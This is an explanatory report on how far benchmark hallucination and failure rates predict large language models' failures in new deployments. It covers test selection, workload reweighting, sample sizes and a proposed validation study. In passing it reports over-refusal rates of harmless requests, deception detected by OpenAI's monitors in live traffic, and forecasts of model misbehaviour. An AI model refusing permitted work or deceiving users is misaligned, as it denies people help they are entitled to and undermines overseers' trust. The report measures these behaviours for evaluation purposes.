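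Deniz and colleagues' results for harmful requests show that averaging different kinds of tests can make a score a poor predictor of how models rank on new requests. The fixed safety score combined seven tests of whether models refuse harmful requests with two tests of whether their output contains harmful language. It had almost no relation to the ranking on new harmful requests. Kendall's τ, the share of model pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order, was −0.02. With only the seven refusal tests, τ rose to 0.67, meaning that about five pairs in six kept their order. A "reliability" score that averaged evasive and unsupported answers could have the same problem, because models that give fewer of one often give more of the other.

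### Why levels change

The questions in a test are rarely a random sample of what people ask. For the FACTS recall test, Cheng and colleagues started with questions that reflected the interests of many users, then chose the least common topics among them. Gemini 2.5 Pro used web search to draft an answer to each question. Five open-weight models then tried to answer from memory, and the researchers kept only the questions that all five got wrong.

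Suppose users ask a model 900 easy questions and 100 hard ones. It gets 2% of the easy questions and 60% of the hard ones wrong, so its overall error rate is 7.8%. On a test that keeps only the hard questions, its error rate would be 60%. Calculating the overall rate from that result requires knowing how many questions the test left out and how often the model got them wrong.

How questions are selected can also affect rankings. Cheng and colleagues filtered the recall questions with open-weight models to avoid bias for or against the proprietary models under test. But for the search test, they dropped every question that Gemini 2.5 Flash could answer without searching. Other models could still answer some of the remaining questions from memory, while Gemini 2.5 Flash had to find nearly everything online. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the lowest accuracy of the 15 models on that test, and the filter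 may be part of the reason.

A test's designers can also change the measured rate without changing the task, as Artificial Analysis did when it removed the easier questions from AA-Omniscience. The company keeps some of the questions private, and across 86 models the net scores on the public and private questions have a correlation of 0.991 and an average difference of 0.2 points. The test is therefore highly repeatable, and there is little sign that models had memorised the public questions. But both sets come from the same pool and share a format and grading rules, so the correlation does not show that the scores predict failures on summaries, web searches or even easier recall questions.

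Deniz and colleagues compared old and new questions, and their results show that a simple conversion factor would not work. They count only wrong answers as hallucinations.

| Model | Hallucination rate, fixed questions | Hallucination rate, new questions | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 16.1% | 7.1% | 2.3 |
| Phi-4 | 41.6% | 12.9% | 3.2 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 66.8% | 53.6% | 1.2 |

All three models stay in the same order, but the gap between GPT-5 and Phi-4 shrinks from 25.5 percentage points to 5.8. Dividing every model's old rate by the same number would predict some of the new rates badly.

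A model's rates on two tasks are occasionally similar. Claude 3.5 refused about 33% of the harmless requests in the fixed over-refusal tests and 32% of the new ones. But Claude 4.5's rate fell from 17.7% on the fixed tests to 3.2% on the new requests, so Claude 3.5's similar rates may be a coincidence.

### When the direction carries over

A company deciding whether to upgrade a model may need to know only whether failures will rise or fall. The FACTS results include four models and their successors from the same product line. The table shows the change in each score in percentage points, where positive numbers are improvements.

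| Old and new model | Grounding | Recall, share right | Search, share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro | −5.2 | +13.2 | +19.9 |
| GPT-5, GPT-5.1 | −19.6 | −12.5 | −15.3 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus, Claude 4.5 Opus | +7.3 | −2.7 | +8.2 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet, Claude 4.5 Sonnet | +5.7 | +8.6 | +3.5 |

In two of the four upgrades, all three scores moved in the same direction. A company that switched its document assistant from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3 Pro because of the recall and search results would probably have seen more unsupported claims. Claude Opus's 2.7-point drop on recall could be due to chance, but the share of its attempted answers that were correct fell by about 12 points, so its answers from memory became less reliable.

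OpenAI's own figures show a sharper reversal. Its monitors detected less deception in live traffic with GPT-5.2 Thinking than with GPT-5.1, yet the newer model was far more likely to answer questions about missing images. The effects of other changes also depend on the task. Web search halved Claude Opus 4.5's average failure rate on HalluHard but did not help with programming, and more reasoning had no consistent effect on the FaithJudge results.

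It is easier to predict whether a rate will rise or fall when the mix of tasks stays the same. In the OpenAI replay experiments, Williams and colleagues correctly predicted the direction of change in misbehaviour in 84% of the cases where the rate changed by at least half. The old and new models served the same product, so the workload changed little.

A high correlation between predicted and actual rates can be misleading. In the same study, the correlation was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale across 60 combinations of model release and type of misbehaviour. But the rates for different types ranged from about one to several hundred per 100,000 responses. Across such a wide range, any method that separates rare misbehaviour from common misbehaviour will score well, even if its predictions are sometimes wrong by a factor of 20, as they were here for browser misuse.

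### Reweighting for a different workload

If the failure rate for each type of task is known, one can estimate the overall rate for a workload by weighting each task by its share:

overall rate = Σ (share of task × failure rate on task)

Suppose a help desk and a law firm are choosing between two invented models, C and D.

| Task | Help desk's share | Law firm's share | Model C fails | Model D fails |
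|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short question about a supplied passage | 80% | 20% | 3% | 5% |
| Summary of a long report | 15% | 30% | 12% | 12% |
| Researched answer with citations | 5% | 50% | 30% | 16% |

Model C would fail on 5.7% of the help desk's requests and 19.2% of the law firm's, while Model D would fail on 6.6% and 12.6%. If they care only about the failure rate, the help desk should prefer C and the law firm should prefer D, so a single leaderboard could not rank the models correctly for both.

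*Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals* (2026) formalizes this calculation for the case where the mix of request types changes but the distribution of outcomes within each type does not. *Importance Sampling is All You Need* (2025) applies the same idea to programming tests. Its method estimates how common each old prompt would be in the new test and weights the old results accordingly, instead of sorting prompts into a few types.

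The calculation works only if two conditions hold. The model must be as likely to fail on a given kind of request in the new workload as in the original sample, and that sample must include every kind of request in the new workload. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) states these conditions for a related problem. If the help desk's users never upload scanned contracts, the help desk's data cannot predict how a model will handle the law firm's scanned contracts.

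The first condition often fails because "a summary of a long report" covers many different requests. The instructions alone can change the rate, as one added sentence did in Mohammadi's pilot. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026) varied the structure or wording of prompts in eight hallucination benchmarks and found "severe multiplicity", meaning that different versions of a prompt often led to different results on the same question. Such changes may cancel out in an average, but not if one company's users consistently write a kind of prompt that causes more errors.

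Error rates can also vary by language. The chatbots in the Stanford news test were least accurate in Hindi, so a company that expanded into India could see more errors even if its customers asked for the same kinds of help.

Follow-up questions cause a further problem, because a model's earlier answers become part of the next prompt. Failures rose from turn to turn on HalluHard, so a rate from single questions would probably be too low for a long research conversation. In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues found no meaningful gain from simulating several turns, but they were predicting general misbehaviour in ChatGPT, where many conversations are short.

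Real workloads can differ greatly even within one product. In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) grouped English prompts from WildChat by date, type of user and region. Their measure of overlap, on which lower values mean greater differences, averaged 0.54 between earlier and later prompts and 0.05 between regions. They then compared small models trained on one group's prompts with models trained on prompts that matched the test group. GPT-4o preferred the matched model's answer 73% of the time on average. The experiment did not measure failure rates, so it does not show how much hallucination would vary between the groups.

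Dividing tasks into narrower types makes the fixed-rate assumption more plausible but requires more data. For example, three tasks, ten languages and two document lengths make 60 combinations, and sampling 500 answers from each would require 30,000 in total.

Reweighting also makes the estimate less precise. Suppose researchers sample 1,000 of model C's answers at the help desk. Only about 50 will be researched answers with citations, the task that makes up half of the law firm's workload. The margin of error would be about 1.4 points for the help desk's rate of 5.7%, but about 6.5 points for the law firm's rate of 19.2% when estimated from the same sample. A sample of 1,000 answers taken at the law firm would have a margin of about 2.3 points.

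### How many answers a rate requires

For a simple random sample, the number of answers needed to estimate a rate *p* to within a margin *e*, with 95% confidence, is

*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *e*²

Estimating a 1% rate to within 0.2 percentage points takes about 9,500 answers, while estimating a 5% rate to within one point takes about 1,800. Comparing two good models takes many more. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference between failure rates of 1.0% and 1.2%, researchers would need about 43,000 answers from each model if the two samples were independent.

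These figures assume that the answers are independent. If a sample contains five answers per user, and failures for the same user have a correlation of 0.2, the required number of answers rises by a factor of 1.8, from 9,500 to about 17,000. Sampling one answer per user avoids this increase, but heavy users then count too little unless the researchers weight the answers.

The formula also applies to each task separately. If 5% of requests come with a document, a random sample must contain about 190,000 requests to include 9,500 with a document. Sampling those requests at a higher rate and then weighting them by their true share requires far fewer requests in total.

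Checking the judge adds human work. If a judge flags 200 of 9,500 answers as failures, people could review all 200 to remove the false alarms, but they also need to look for missed failures among the other 9,300. If they checked 1,000 of those and found none, the failure rate among the passed answers could still be as high as about 0.3%. That is roughly 28 missed failures, enough to raise an overall estimate from 1.0% to 1.3%. Checking 3,000 without finding a failure would reduce this uncertainty to about 0.1 percentage points.

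### A study that could settle the question

The studies above compare test scores with other test scores, or forecasts for a product with that product's later traffic. A decisive study would measure the same models in several deployments and try to predict their failure rates in new deployments. For example, it could cover five models and ten deployments, including a public chatbot, a law firm's document assistant, a hospital's search tool and customer service systems in several languages.

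1. In each deployment, the researchers take a random sample of requests and have all five models answer them. Using the same requests for every model prevents differences between users from affecting the ranking.
2. They record the type of task, the language, the length of any document, and whether the request has a source that could settle it. Reviewers who have not seen the answers decide whether the request could properly be answered.
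3. They label every answer for both unsupported claims and evasion, and report each failure as a share of all requests, along with the share of requests that have no applicable source.
4. People check a random sample of the judge's labels for each model in each deployment, including answers that the judge passed.
5. The researchers use six deployments to estimate the failure rate for each task. They then register predictions for the other four before anyone labels an answer from those deployments.

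Each model needs its own human checks because a judge's errors can differ between models even on the same prompts. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) proposes testing whether the human labels and the corrected judge scores have the same average for each model. If the averages differ, researchers should correct the judge again or decline to report a level.

For the four new deployments, the researchers would register the reweighted rate alongside two simpler predictions: the average rate from the first six deployments and the model's failure rate on a public benchmark. Simple predictions can be hard to beat, as Williams and colleagues found when they compared their forecasts with the previous model's rates.

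The study should score predictions of level, ranking and direction of change separately. Suppose it predicts failure rates of 19% for model C and 13% for model D at the law firm, and the measured rates are 10% and 7%. Both predicted rates are almost twice the measured ones, but the ranking is right. To test direction, the researchers could predict whether adding web search or a stricter instruction would make each type of failure more or less common. They should score evasive answers separately from unsupported claims, since a change that reduces unsupported claims may simply make the model decline more often.

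Registration needs strict rules about later changes. Williams and colleagues registered their forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4 was released. They improved their method and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but one day before they looked at the outcomes. After seeing the results, they found and corrected two errors. The p-value for their comparison with tests on difficult prompts went from 0.13 to 0.006 and then to 0.047, and they say the final result should not count as confirmation. A new study could reduce this problem by testing all its code on the first six deployments while an independent group holds the labels for the other four.

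Measuring a failure rate of about 5% to within one percentage point would require about 1,800 requests from each deployment, or 18,000 in total. The five models would produce 90,000 answers to these, far fewer than the roughly 700,000 responses that Williams and colleagues used to check their GPT-5.4 forecasts. Access to conversations would probably be harder to arrange than computing power, because the most useful ones contain confidential documents. Each organisation could keep its conversations on its own systems, have its own reviewers label them under shared rules, and release only the counts.

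If the reweighted rates came close to the measured ones in all four new deployments, companies could estimate their failure rates from a shared table of task results and their own mix of requests. If only the rankings of the models matched, companies could use published tests to choose a model but would still need to measure its failure rate themselves. If neither matched, they would have to test several models on their own traffic before choosing one.
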